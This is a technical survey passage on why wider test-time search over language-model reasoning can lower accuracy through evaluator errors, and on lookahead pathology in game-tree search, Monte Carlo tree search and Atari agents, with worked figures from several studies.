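In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of evaluator affects wider search. They used three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on the 5,975 questions of MR-BEN, which cover ten subjects in mathematics, science, medicine and logic. At width k, the system generated k continuations for each of k partial solutions and chose among the k² candidates.

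One scorer was perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Each model scored its own reasoning, giving higher scores to text it predicted better, so this method needed no extra training. The other scorer was a process reward model trained on mathematics. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Model and scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
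| Qwen, perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama, perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral, perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen, process reward model | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama, process reward model | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral, process reward model | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

Width 1 involves no selection, so it is the baseline without search. With perplexity, Llama lost 5.4 points at width 4 and Mistral lost 3.9, while all three models gained 3.4 to 8.9 points with the process reward model. Wider beams required too much compute to test, so the experiment can't show whether the gains would eventually reverse.

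The losses are less certain than they appear in the table. They are about 1.5 and 1.2 standard errors if the measurements at the two widths are independent. The evidence is probably stronger than that, because the standard errors include differences between subjects, which affect both widths.

The same pattern holds for other models. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, ran beam search on eight open models, keeping the partial answers to which each model assigned the highest probability. On competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, wider beams either lowered accuracy or did not improve it. For the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, accuracy dropped sharply at beam widths above 2.

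### Testing the noise explanation

Dalal and colleagues attribute the losses to selection bias, which some of them had already studied in Atari-playing programs in 2021. In their model, one of n candidates is correct and the others are equally wrong. The correct one is better by a quality gap D, and the scorer adds independent normal noise with standard deviation s to every score. The highest of the n − 1 wrong scores then exceeds its true value by roughly

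$$s\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}$$

The single correct candidate gets no such bonus. The bonus equals the quality gap when the number of candidates is

$$\hat n = 1+\exp\!\left(\frac{D^2}{2s^2}\right)$$

and Dalal and colleagues expect search to do harm beyond this limit. If the gap equals the noise, the limit is 2.6 candidates, too few even for width 2. If the gap is twice the noise, the limit is 8.4 candidates, or width 2. At three times the noise, it is 91 candidates, or width 9. A modest improvement in the scorer would therefore allow a much wider search.

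The researchers didn't measure D or s. They inferred from the results that the limit was width 1 for perplexity and at least width 4 for the process reward model, so the experiment doesn't test the formula independently.

The formula also calculates the point where the highest score among the wrong candidates matches the correct candidate's score, but search does harm only if its pick is worse, on average, than a random candidate. Search can't do harm in this sense when all scores have the same normally distributed noise, because a higher score is then always evidence of higher quality. When the gap between the correct and wrong candidates' average scores equals the standard deviation of the noise, the top-scoring candidate among 16 is correct about 26% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick.

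Success does fall as n grows in this model, from 76% with two candidates to 26% with 16. But that is because the model contains exactly one correct candidate however large the pool is. Real candidates are samples from the base policy, so a larger pool usually contains more correct ones. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the success rate for this more realistic case. If a share p of candidates is correct, the highest-scoring of n is correct with probability

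$$n\,p\;\mathbb{E}\big[H(Y)^{\,n-1}\big]$$

where Y is the score of a random correct candidate and H(Y) is the probability that a random candidate scores lower. With p = 60% and a gap equal to the noise, success rises from 60% without selection to 81% with four candidates and 91% with 16. More noise would make the gain smaller but couldn't turn it into a loss. This also holds over many steps, since equal noise makes each correct path at least as likely to survive a selection as each wrong one.

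Dalal and colleagues examined 2,770 selections that Mistral made by perplexity on biology questions. In 44% of them, the top two scores differed by less than 0.1, which they describe as nearly random selection. Random selection would explain why search didn't help Qwen, but not Llama's loss, because a random choice among samples is on average no worse than a single sample. If the measured losses are real, they must have a further cause.

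A more likely cause is that the scorer systematically favors fluent but wrong steps. Suppose 30% of the possible next steps contain the same plausible mistake, and the scorer always ranks these steps first. A single sample makes the mistake 30% of the time, but the mistake fills every place in the beam 35% of the time at width 2, 54% at width 3 and 75% at width 4. Wider beams make it easier for one kind of mistake to fill every place because the pool of possible steps grows with the square of the width, while the number of places grows only in proportion to it.

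Dalal and colleagues looked at 25 questions that Mistral answered correctly at width 1 and incorrectly at width 4. The wrong path consistently had the better score, in one case −2.84 against −6.71. This fits a systematic preference but is weak evidence for one, because a search for high scores will find higher scores whatever kind of error the scorer makes.

Iyengar's data on other evaluators show more directly that errors can be shared rather than random. Eight language models judged 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems, and a third of these answers were each accepted by at least six of the models. If the models had erred independently at the same average rate, only about 15% of the answers would have been accepted by that many, so some wrong answers are more convincing than others.

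Unequal noise is another possible cause in systems that estimate probabilities from samples. A next token that appears once in 100 draws gets an estimated probability of 1%, even if its true probability is one in a million. In cases constructed by He and colleagues, these overestimated tokens displace the correct path. If the correct token has a probability of 2% there, the search fails at least half the time with up to 156 samples per partial solution. Discarding rarely drawn tokens before ranking greatly reduces the number of samples needed.

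### Guided search against repeated sampling

An early study, *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024), found that the best search method depends on the question's difficulty and the compute budget. The researchers used process reward models to guide Google's PaLM 2 on MATH problems. They first trained an evaluator on PRM800K, which contains human labels of GPT-4's solutions. Even best-of-n easily exploited this evaluator's errors, probably because PaLM 2's solutions differed too much from GPT-4's. They then trained an evaluator on continuations of PaLM 2's own partial solutions. With that evaluator, beam search beat best-of-n on harder questions and with small budgets, but did worse on easier questions and with large budgets.

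Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with repeated sampling, which draws complete solutions independently and uses no evaluator. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models on GSM8K and MATH. The evaluator for beam search was either a process reward model or a value model that predicts whether a partial solution will lead to the right answer.

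They measured success by coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. Coverage doesn't measure whether the system could pick out that solution, so it matches what a user receives only where something else, such as a proof checker, can identify a correct answer. They compared the methods at equal numbers of finished solutions, but beam search used much more computation than repeated sampling because it scored eight candidates per step for every solution it kept.

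The table gives the coverage of beam search minus that of repeated sampling on MATH, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath 7B. Level 5 problems are the hardest.

| Difficulty | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
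| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

With one finished solution, where coverage is the same as accuracy, guided search leads at every difficulty level, but with 32 solutions it falls behind at every level, and by much more on hard problems than on easy ones. When the researchers left Level 5 problems out of the training data, the value model's deficit on those problems grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points.

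As the number of solutions grew, the coverage of guided search mostly kept rising, but more slowly than that of repeated sampling. Coverage also favors varied solutions, which repeated sampling produces in large numbers. A second test increased the number of candidates per step while keeping the number of solutions at eight. Coverage then failed to improve and sometimes fell. This result is closer to overoptimization than the slower growth in the first test, because the search was choosing the same number of paths from a larger pool.

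To find out why searches failed, Yu, Li and Wang completed each partial solution several times and counted a path as valid if any completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches with the value model, the system generated valid paths at some step and then discarded all of them. In the rest, the base policy failed to produce a valid path at some step. The system discarded all the valid paths most often when few candidates were valid, which is to be expected on hard problems.

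### Sampling steps instead of ranking them

One remedy is to give lower-scoring paths some chance of survival. Yu, Li and Wang did this by giving a path with score v the weight $e^{v/T}$, the same kind of weighting as in soft best-of-n, with the temperature T in place of 1/β. On MATH, the share of selections that kept at least one valid path rose by 2.8 percentage points at T = 0.1 and by 6.1 at T = 10.

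At T = 10, the evaluator has almost no influence: if scores lie between 0 and 1, a path with the top score is only about 10% more likely to be kept than one with the lowest. So nearly random selection did better on this measure than following the evaluator's ranking. But a varied selection makes it easier to keep at least one valid path out of eight, and the researchers didn't show that final answers improved as much.

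Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency goes further by letting each solution develop independently. The base policy proposes a next step, and the system accepts it with probability

$$(V \times Q)^{\alpha}$$

where V is the estimated probability that the step is correct and Q is the estimated probability that the solution can still reach the right answer from there. If the system rejects five proposals in a row, it picks one of them at random, favoring those with higher scores. It builds five solutions this way and returns the most common answer.

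The exponent α sets how strongly the evaluators' scores affect which steps the system accepts. If one step has a V × Q of 0.72 and another 0.50, the first is 1.4 times as likely to be accepted at α = 1 and 38 times as likely at α = 10. But because the system considers at most five proposals per step, no step can become more than five times as common as under the base policy. At α = 10, the system rejected all five proposals at two thirds of the steps, so this limit often applied.

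Fadeeva and colleagues tested the method on five benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and logic. The base policy was a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the evaluators were two versions of a 7-billion-parameter process reward model trained on mathematics. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Method | MATH | ScienceQA | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 70.6 | 56.0 | 47.9 |
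| Majority vote of 25 samples | 76.5 | 63.4 | 56.2 |
| Vote of 25 samples, weighted by V | 80.5 | 67.0 | 59.4 |
| Beam search on V | 77.4 | 44.8 | 46.0 |
| Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency, α = 10 | 81.1 | 70.3 | 63.1 |

Beam search helped on MATH, which resembles the evaluator's training data, but on ScienceQA it scored 11 points lower than a single sample. In tests of wider beams on 100 problems from each of three benchmarks, accuracy did not decline on MATH, but it fell from about width 3 on ScienceQA and width 5 on OlympiadBench, a set of harder mathematics problems. Because these losses are in the accuracy of the returned answer, they are stronger evidence of harm than a deficit in coverage.

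The effect of search also depends on the base policy. With a Llama model, beam search on V cut accuracy on logic puzzles from 29% to 14%. With a Gemma model and the same evaluator, beam search beat a single sample on all five benchmarks.

One OlympiadBench problem shows how a search can fail even when every step is correct. In the problem, each term of a sequence is twice the previous one plus one, and the task is to find how many related numbers can be prime. Beam search calculated the terms one by one up to the twenty-first and never began the argument about primes. The evaluator scored nearly every step 1.000 because each calculation was correct, while the steps of a successful solution scored between 0.90 and 0.99. The method also uses Q because V measures correctness rather than progress.

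Much of the improvement comes from parts other than the random acceptance of steps. Ranking by V × Q instead of V alone raised the average accuracy of beam search from 46.0% to 53.6%. Taking a majority vote over the surviving solutions raised it to 60.8%. Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency added only 2.3 points more, at the best of four settings of α. Its advantage was smaller in some other tests. With the Gemma model, its best average was 70.4%, against 70.2% for the weighted vote of 25 samples. The researchers estimate that it also used about six times as much computation as a plain majority vote of 25 samples.

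Fadeeva and colleagues also added random noise to the evaluators' scores. Accuracy generally fell as the noise increased, but the new method was fairly stable, especially on ScienceQA, where beam search lost more accuracy. These results show some resistance to random errors, but they provide little evidence about systematic errors, which random noise doesn't imitate.

A systematic error in the evaluator can lead to a wrong answer even when a majority vote of the base policy's samples is right. One question asked whether "pink" would appear on a dictionary page with the guide words "parrot" and "property". It would, because it falls between them alphabetically, and the majority vote got this right. Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency returned the wrong answer because the evaluator preferred solutions based on whether the words were related in meaning.

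### Stronger generators and fixed checks

An evaluator's error rate also depends on the model whose outputs it checks. Iyengar compared programs that 17 language models wrote for HumanEval, a set of coding problems. The original tests served as the evaluator, and a more extensive set of tests served as the standard for correctness. The share of wrong programs that passed the original tests ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This share was almost always higher for more accurate models, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

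Passing programs from stronger models can still be more reliable. Suppose a strong model is wrong 10% of the time, a weak one is wrong 90% of the time, and all correct programs pass. With the two shares above, about 3% of the strong model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's. But a developer who measured the tests' false-positive rate on the weak model would greatly underestimate it for the strong one.

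Reward models behave differently because the threshold applied to their scores can be adjusted. For 16 of 19 reward models, wrong mathematics answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model passed a fixed threshold more often than those from an 8-billion-parameter one. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each generator so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for only 9 of the 19. Its answers had mostly scored higher whether they were right or wrong. This shift matters for any system that accepts outputs above a fixed score. It doesn't affect beam search or best-of-n when all the candidates come from one model, because those methods use only the ranking.

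## When looking further ahead makes a game program play worse

Game programs also search step by step, but an opponent chooses every second step. In chess, looking further ahead usually leads to better moves, and hardware that allowed deeper minimax search was a key reason for the success of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. But around 1980, D. F. Beal and Dana Nau independently found games in which minimax with an imperfect evaluator picks the right move less often as it searches deeper. Judea Pearl analyzed the effect soon afterwards, and researchers now call it lookahead pathology.

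When plain minimax plays worse at greater depth, the harm comes from how it combines the evaluator's scores on the way back up the tree. Most of the failures described so far arise because the search favors whatever the evaluator overrates, as best-of-n does. Plain minimax examines every line of play to the chosen depth, whatever the scores, so the evaluator's errors don't affect which positions it examines.

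### How errors pass up the tree

In a simple model game, every position has two legal moves and every game ends in a win or a loss. A position is won if the program can force a win from it, and lost if the opponent can. The program searches to a fixed depth, where its evaluator labels each position as won or lost. Each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong.

One level higher, the opponent is to move, so minimax labels a position won only if both replies lead to positions labeled won.

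| The two replies lead to | Correct label | The search is wrong if | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two won positions | Won | it mislabels at least one | 1 − 0.9² = 19% |
| Two lost positions | Lost | it mislabels both | 0.1² = 1% |
| One of each | Lost | it mislabels only the lost one | 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% |

If the program had applied the evaluator directly to the higher position, it would have been wrong 10% of the time. The extra level of search reduces the error in the second and third rows but nearly doubles it in the first. In the first row, the minimum of two noisy labels comes out too low, which is selection bias in the opposite direction.

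In *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018) give this analysis and show that the error grows only in positions where the player to move loses whatever they do. Any game that both sides can win contains such positions. The paper concludes that every interesting game has positions where a shallower search would be more accurate, even if deeper search helps overall.

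The added error can persist at the next level up. Suppose the program is to move and can reach either the position in the first row, which wins, or the one in the third, which loses. The program's position is therefore won. The search misses the win if it mislabels the first-row position (19%) and correctly labels the other as lost (91%), which happens 17.3% of the time. Two levels of search have raised the error rate from 10% to 17.3%.

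Whether the error keeps growing depends on how often the winning side has more than one winning move. In the next table, the program must choose between a winning move and a losing one, and it picks at random if both get the same label. The evaluator is wrong 10% of the time at every depth, and its errors are independent. The middle column describes a balanced game with wins and losses assigned at random to the final positions. In that game, both moves win in about 24% of the positions that the player to move can win.

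| Levels searched below the move | Wrong choices: winner always has one winning move | Wrong choices: random mix | Wrong choices: both of the winner's moves always win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 17% | 14% | 3% |
| 4 | 27% | 19% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 36% | 25% | under 0.01% |
| 10 | 47% | 37% | under 0.01% |

In the last column, the search overlooks a win only if it mislabels two winning moves, so the errors disappear as the search deepens. In the other two columns, they accumulate until the choice is little better than random. By then, the search gives nearly all positions at the same level the same label, regardless of who is really winning. *Minimax Pathology and Real Number Minimax Model* (2004) gives the general calculation for balanced win-loss games and finds that the error approaches 50% as depth increases.

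### Pearl's board-splitting game

*An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) shows that pathology can occur even with a sensible evaluator. It uses a game that Pearl devised to study the efficiency of search. The board is a grid of randomly placed ones and zeros. One player splits the board vertically and discards half, then the other splits what is left horizontally and discards half, and they alternate until one square remains. The player who moves last wins if that square is a one. The evaluator counts the ones on the remaining board, since more ones make a win for the last player more likely.

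Nau calculated how often minimax finds the right move when one move wins and the other loses. He then simulated a variant in which each move in the tree gets a value of +1 or −1 at random, and a final square is a one if the values on the path to it add up to more than zero. Positions that share most of their path therefore tend to have similar prospects. The table shows the results with 14 moves left to play.

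| Search depth | Right choices, Pearl's game | Right choices, related positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.1% | 87.7% |
| 5 | 57.5% | 93.6% |
| 9 | 55.6% | 96.6% |
| 12 | 50.1% | 98.1% |

In Pearl's game, searching 12 moves deep is no better than tossing a coin. Searching 13 moves deep produces no mistakes, because the boards it reaches have only two squares and the number of ones determines the result. When positions are related, the same evaluator and search procedure do better with every extra level shown in the table.

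### Why chess programs gain from depth

Nau suggested that chess resembles the second game. A strong chess position tends to lead to other strong positions, because a single move changes little of the board. The tree then contains regions where one side has many ways to win, as in the last column of the earlier table. In those regions, minimax corrects errors instead of multiplying them.

According to Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko, Pearl accepted that strong dependence between neighboring positions could remove pathology. But he doubted that the dependence in chess is strong enough, because few chess positions are so strong that a player couldn't ruin them with one bad move.

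The evaluator's errors may also be related. If it overrates every position at the search horizon by the same amount, the order of the positions and the chosen move stay the same. Zuckerman and colleagues describe an experiment by Sadikov's team on the endgame of king and rook against king. Deeper search could make the values less accurate but improve the choice of move, because the evaluator's bias was similar across the horizon. This is a reason to judge a search by the moves it chooses rather than by the accuracy of its scores.

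Pearl's own explanation was that many lines in chess end early. A checkmate in the middle of the tree has an exact value, and so does any position from which the search can find a forced mate. Pearl called these early endings traps. A deeper search finds more of them, and their exact values can offset the errors that minimax adds. In board splitting, every line has the same length, so none ends early.

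In *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, written in the 1980s, Abramson (2013) tested this explanation without changing the rules of board splitting. Some unfinished boards are already decided. For example, if a whole row consists of ones, the player who splits horizontally can keep that row to the end and win. Abramson compared an evaluator that only counted ones with a second evaluator that also recognized three such patterns and gave them the highest or lowest possible score. For each setting, he ran 100 random games between a player who saw only the next moves and one who looked further ahead.

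With the plain count, deeper lookahead reduced the number of wins on some of the larger boards. With the pattern-recognizing evaluator, this decline disappeared in every case. The new evaluator also did better where deeper lookahead had not hurt the plain count. In one 12-move game, a player who looked 10 moves ahead won 90 times out of 100 with the new evaluator, compared with 66 with the plain count.

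The experiment supports Pearl's explanation, but the new evaluator also became more reliable with depth, which could have helped on its own. It became more reliable because complete rows of ones are far more common on small boards. If each square is a one with probability 0.382, as in Nau's version of the game, about 0.4% of eight-by-eight boards have such a row, compared with 8% of four-by-four boards and 27% of two-by-two boards.

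Lustrek, Gams and Bratko argue in *Why Minimax Works* (2005) that pathology disappears if the evaluator is more reliable at deeper positions, even if the game tree has no other special property. But a small improvement is not enough. In the balanced game with a random mix of wins and losses, small errors grow by about half with every two levels, so an evaluator's errors would have to fall by about a third over the same two levels to break even. Abramson reports that Pearl required even more, an improvement of more than 50% at each level.

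Nau's evaluator became much more accurate toward the end of the game, yet deeper search still did worse. When he used the count of ones to choose directly between the next two boards, it was right 60% of the time with 14 moves left and 95% with three left. Nau also consulted experts on chess programs, who disagreed that such programs escape pathology because their evaluators improve toward the end. The evaluators of the time were notoriously poor in endgames. Improving accuracy is therefore a weaker explanation for why chess programs in general escape pathology than the exact scores search gets from finished lines.

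### Three factors and some real games

Nau, Luštrek and colleagues brought these explanations together in *When is it better not to look ahead?* (2010). They simulated many artificial game trees and varied three properties: branching factor (the number of moves available in each position), local similarity (how closely the true values of nearby positions agree) and granularity (the number of different scores the evaluator can give). Pathology was more likely, and more severe, with many moves, little similarity and few possible scores.

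*Pathology in Heuristic Search* (Luštrek, 2008) explains why branching and granularity interact. At each level, minimax keeps one score out of every b, where b is the branching factor. Alternating between maxima and minima removes the highest and lowest scores. If the evaluator has only a few possible scores, just two are left after a few levels, and the tree behaves like the win-loss trees above. A larger branching factor speeds this up, so a game with more moves per position needs an evaluator with finer scores.

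Local similarity is the most widely accepted of the three explanations. According to Zuckerman and colleagues, the 2010 study also showed that two other proposed causes are special cases of it. One is whether players can reach the same position by several routes, and the other is whether the evaluator judges enough positions on each level reliably.

Nau and colleagues then looked for and found pathology in chess endgames, the African board game kalah and the 8-puzzle, a one-player sliding-tile puzzle. In the chess endgames, deeper search helped overall but made decisions worse in 5.5% to 9.2% of positions. In the 8-puzzle, the share was 19.7%.

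In kalah, looking further ahead made play worse throughout the game when enough moves were available. But the researchers had changed the rules to simplify the experiment. They limited the number of moves, let players move from empty pits, and removed the extra turn for dropping the last seed in the right place. The result is therefore weaker evidence about kalah as people play it.

### Same evaluator, different search

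If pathology comes from the way minimax combines scores, a program should be able to avoid it without a better evaluator. Zuckerman and colleagues designed error-minimizing minimax, a search procedure, to do this. It passes each label up the tree with an estimate of its error rate. At every position, it keeps either the search result or the evaluator's direct assessment, whichever has the lower estimated error.

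In the example above, the new procedure would reject the search result for the position with a 19% error and use the evaluator's own label, which has a 10% error. The chance of overlooking the win one level up then falls from 17.3% to 9.1% (0.10 × 0.91).

On Pearl's game with 11 moves and an evaluator that was wrong 20% of the time, the new procedure made over 20% more correct decisions than minimax at a search depth of seven. Deeper search made minimax's decisions worse, but the new procedure's declined only slightly, between depths seven and nine. Zuckerman and colleagues attribute this drop to cases where the procedure misclassified the position. In the modified version of kalah, the new procedure won more games than minimax at every depth tested.

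In Pearl's game both programs used the same evaluator and searched to the same depth, so their results differ only because of how they combined the labels. But the procedure has drawbacks that limit its use. It assumes that errors are independent, although an evaluator that misjudges a position is likely to misjudge the positions that follow from it. It also needs an estimate of the evaluator's error rate. And it can't calculate errors for the branches that minimax programs usually skip through alpha-beta pruning, so in games without much pathology it would have to do more work to search to the same depth.

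### Pathology in Monte Carlo tree search

Averaging might seem to protect Monte Carlo tree search from these errors. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, tested whether it does. They studied UCT, the most popular version, which follows the move with the largest value of

$$\bar Q_a + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_a}}$$

where $\bar Q_a$ is the average evaluation of move $a$ so far, $n$ is the number of visits to the current position and $n_a$ the number of visits to the move. A larger $c$ makes the search spend more time on moves it has seldom tried.

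They built artificial games with one adjustable property, the critical rate $\gamma$. When the player to move can win, one randomly chosen move always preserves the win, and each other move loses it with probability $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0$ every move preserves the win, and at $\gamma = 1$ all but one lose it. With two moves per position, these extremes are the last and first columns, respectively, of the earlier table of wrong choices. A program can generate the tree as it goes, so the games can be very deep.

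To find realistic values for the rate, Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled chess positions after 10 and 36 moves, counting both players' moves, with about 20,000 of each. The true results are unknown, so they had the chess engine Stockfish 13 search 20 moves deep and treated a positive score as a win and a negative one as a loss. The rate was above 0.9 in 40% to 50% of the positions. In the later positions, the rates clustered near 0 and 1, with few in between.

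These figures seem to support Pearl's remark that one bad move can ruin most chess positions, but they probably overstate how often a move changes the result. Many chess games end in draws, which this method leaves out. If a position is slightly better for White, a harmless second-best move can change the score from just above zero to just below it, and the method counts this as a win turned into a loss.

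For the main experiments, Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games for each combination of settings, with trees 50 moves deep. The evaluator scored won and lost positions at random, within the ranges of scores that Stockfish gives to won and lost chess positions when it doesn't search. UCT then ran for between 10 and 100,000 iterations. At $\gamma = 1$, more search led to worse choices with every branching factor, evaluator and value of $c$ tested. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the effect appeared mainly when positions had many moves and UCT explored heavily, and at $\gamma = 0.5$ it was almost absent.

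Minimax was also pathological in these games, especially at critical rates of 0.7 and above. This fits the earlier finding about local similarity, since a high rate means that neighboring positions often have opposite results. It fits less well with the finding about granularity, because the pathology occurred even though the evaluator had many possible scores. UCT showed few signs of pathology in Pearl's game, although the researchers could test only small boards.

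The artificial games lack most of the features that protect chess programs from this problem. The evaluator's errors are independent of one another and don't shrink at greater depth, and the search seldom reaches the end of a game. The experiments therefore show only that Monte Carlo tree search can be pathological. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether it is pathological in chess or Go, and they advise developers to plot decision quality against search effort before relying on more search.

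They also proved a result for a perfect evaluator. When $\gamma = 1$ and the search has a budget of $N$ positions, their theorem states that UCT is pathological if

$$c \ge \sqrt{\frac{N^3}{2\ln N}}$$

even if it knows the true value of every position it visits. For a budget of 10,000 positions, $c$ must be at least about 233,000. The formula that UCT borrows from research on slot-machine problems normally uses about 1.4, so the condition is very far from ordinary practice. In the experiments, pathology often appeared at much lower values than the theorem requires.

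With so much exploration, the search ignores the evaluations and fills the tree level by level, so each move's average covers nearly all the positions below it. These averages say less and less about the best move. Suppose there are two moves per position, one of the program's moves wins and the other loses. One level below the winning move, all positions are won, compared with half of those below the losing move. At the second level the shares are 50% and 25%, at the fourth 37.5% and 31.3%, and at the sixth 34.4% and 32.8%. The gap halves with every level. (The paper's formula for these shares has a wrong exponent, but the limit it gives is correct.)

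Most positions in such a tree lie near the bottom, where the gap is smallest. After ten complete levels, the two averages differ by only about one percentage point. The winning move is still slightly ahead, but the next level is usually partly filled, and chance differences in which of its positions the search has reached can outweigh the gap. Minimax would make no mistake with these exact values, because it assumes the winner will choose the one winning move. An average also counts the losing moves that a good player would avoid.

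Nguyen and Ramanujan also ran UCT with exact values and found the same decline when exploration was heavy. Since no position was overrated, the search could not have been exploiting errors in the evaluator. A program that plays worse with more search is therefore not necessarily exploiting its evaluator. To show that it is, a developer would have to compare the scores behind the program's choices with the true values of those positions and check whether the overestimates grow as the search does.

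## Tree search over value networks

Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) came close to making that comparison in *Improve Agents without Retraining*. They ran Atari agents that others had trained, each with and without tree search. Both versions used the same network, and the search had an exact emulator of the game, so any drop in performance had to come from how the search used the network's scores.

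The agents came from Rainbow, an improved form of Q-learning, and had trained on 50 million frames of play. By itself, such an agent takes the action to which its network gives the highest value. With search, the program tries out every sequence of actions to depth $d$ in the emulator, counts the points scored along the way, and applies the network only at the end. The value of action $a$ in state $s$ becomes

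$$\hat Q_d(s,a) = \max_{a_1,\dots,a_d}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{d-1}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^d\,\hat Q(s_d,a_d)\Big]$$

where $s_0=s$, $a_0=a$, $r$ is the exact reward, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The program then takes the action with the highest $\hat Q_d$.

Looking ahead with a perfect emulator often lowered the score, in some games to the level of random play, even though it ought to help. The score fell most in Frostbite, which has 18 actions.

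### What went wrong in Breakout

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. In one frame that Hallak and colleagues show, the ball is dropping and the paddle should move left. For this frame, the network correctly gives "left" the highest value. The one-step search tries each action in the emulator and applies the network to the resulting frames. The frame after "left" gets the lowest values, so the search moves the paddle right.

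Those low values are about right, since the agent is close to losing, but the values after the other actions are too high. The trained agent nearly always moved left in such positions, so its training data contained few examples of the other actions, and the network gave the frames that followed them values closer to the average.

Across whole games, the one-step search agreed with the agent's own choice in 18% of states in Breakout and 1.96% in Frostbite. A random choice would have agreed more often, in 25% of states in Breakout, which has four actions, and 5.6% in Frostbite.

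Hallak and colleagues also measured the Bellman error, which is the difference between the network's direct estimate of an action's value and the value obtained after one exact step in the emulator. Over 200 episodes, the average error was larger for actions the agent would not have taken than for those it would, by a factor of 1.5 in Breakout and 2 in Frostbite. Their explanation is that the highest score tends to be one of the noisiest, as in the earlier example of a familiar option among unfamiliar ones.

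A rough calculation shows that this can produce agreement below chance. Suppose all the actions are equally good, the errors are normal with mean zero, and the errors of the untried actions are larger by the measured factors. The agent's own choice then scores highest about 20% of the time with four actions and 0.5% of the time with 18. In practice, the agent's choice is usually better than the others, which should raise agreement. Yet agreement in Breakout is 18%, below the 20% calculated for four actions. This suggests that the network also overrates unfamiliar frames on average, as it did in the example, as well as scoring them less precisely.

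### The Bellman correction

The remedy is to estimate how much the maximum favors the noisier actions and subtract it. Hallak and colleagues assume that the network's errors at the end of the search have standard deviation $\sigma_o$ if the sequence began with the agent's own choice, and a larger standard deviation $\sigma_e$ if it began with anything else. With $A$ actions and a search of depth $d$, the extra inflation of the other actions is roughly

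$$\sqrt{2\ln A}\,\big(\sigma_e\sqrt{d}-\sigma_o\sqrt{d-1}\big)-\tfrac12(\sigma_e-\sigma_o)$$

The program multiplies the penalty by $\gamma^d$ and subtracts it from the value of every action except the agent's own choice. With 18 actions, $\sigma_o=1$ and $\sigma_e=2$, the penalty at depth 2 is about 3.9 points before discounting, so another action needs a much higher estimated value for the search to choose it. The program estimates the two standard deviations, $\sigma_o$ and $\sigma_e$, by dividing the Bellman errors by $\sqrt2$. The search already calculates these errors in its first step.

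With the correction, search beat the plain Rainbow agent even at depth 1, and the score rose with each added level of depth. At depth 4 it was often more than double the plain agent's score, and in Beam Rider it was about five times as high. Asteroids was the only game where uncorrected search did just as well. The researchers also multiplied the correction by a constant that they tuned for performance. This tuning requires true scores, which a game provides automatically.

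The corrected search used the same network and emulator as the failed one, so the original search failed largely because it relied too heavily on the network's scores for unfamiliar states. Penalizing unfamiliar answers helped best-of-n in much the same way.

Deeper search did not always do more harm: uncorrected search did worst at depth 1 and less badly when it looked further ahead. Hallak and colleagues explain that a deeper search relies more on exact rewards and less on the network. Discounting can account for only a little of this. With $\gamma=0.99$, a common setting for Atari, the weight on the network's value falls from 0.99 at depth 1 to 0.96 at depth 4, while the number of action sequences in Frostbite grows from 18 to about 105,000. The exact rewards themselves probably matter more, because running the emulator four steps ahead shows which sequences have scored points. The formal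 model behind the correction omits this benefit by assuming that rewards don't help to separate good sequences from bad ones.

### Why AlphaZero-style search usually helps

Programs have long combined search with a value function. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) traces the combination from Alan Turing's 1950 chess algorithm, which looked two moves ahead, through a backgammon program with a neural-network evaluator to Deep Blue and AlphaGo. AlphaZero extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi, and KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, has the same basic design. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) estimates that KataGo's network without search plays about as well as one of the top 100 players in Europe. With 128 simulations per move, the same network is already superhuman.

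These value networks learn from games played with search. Like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo learns by playing against itself. If the search steers toward a position that the network overrates, the program tends to lose from there, and the next round of training lowers its estimate of that position. The Rainbow networks in the Atari experiment had never trained with search, so nothing had corrected the errors that search would find.

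Hallak and colleagues also tested this by training agents from scratch, with an uncorrected search choosing every action. The agents used DQN, an older and simpler method than Rainbow, and trained for two days on the same hardware.

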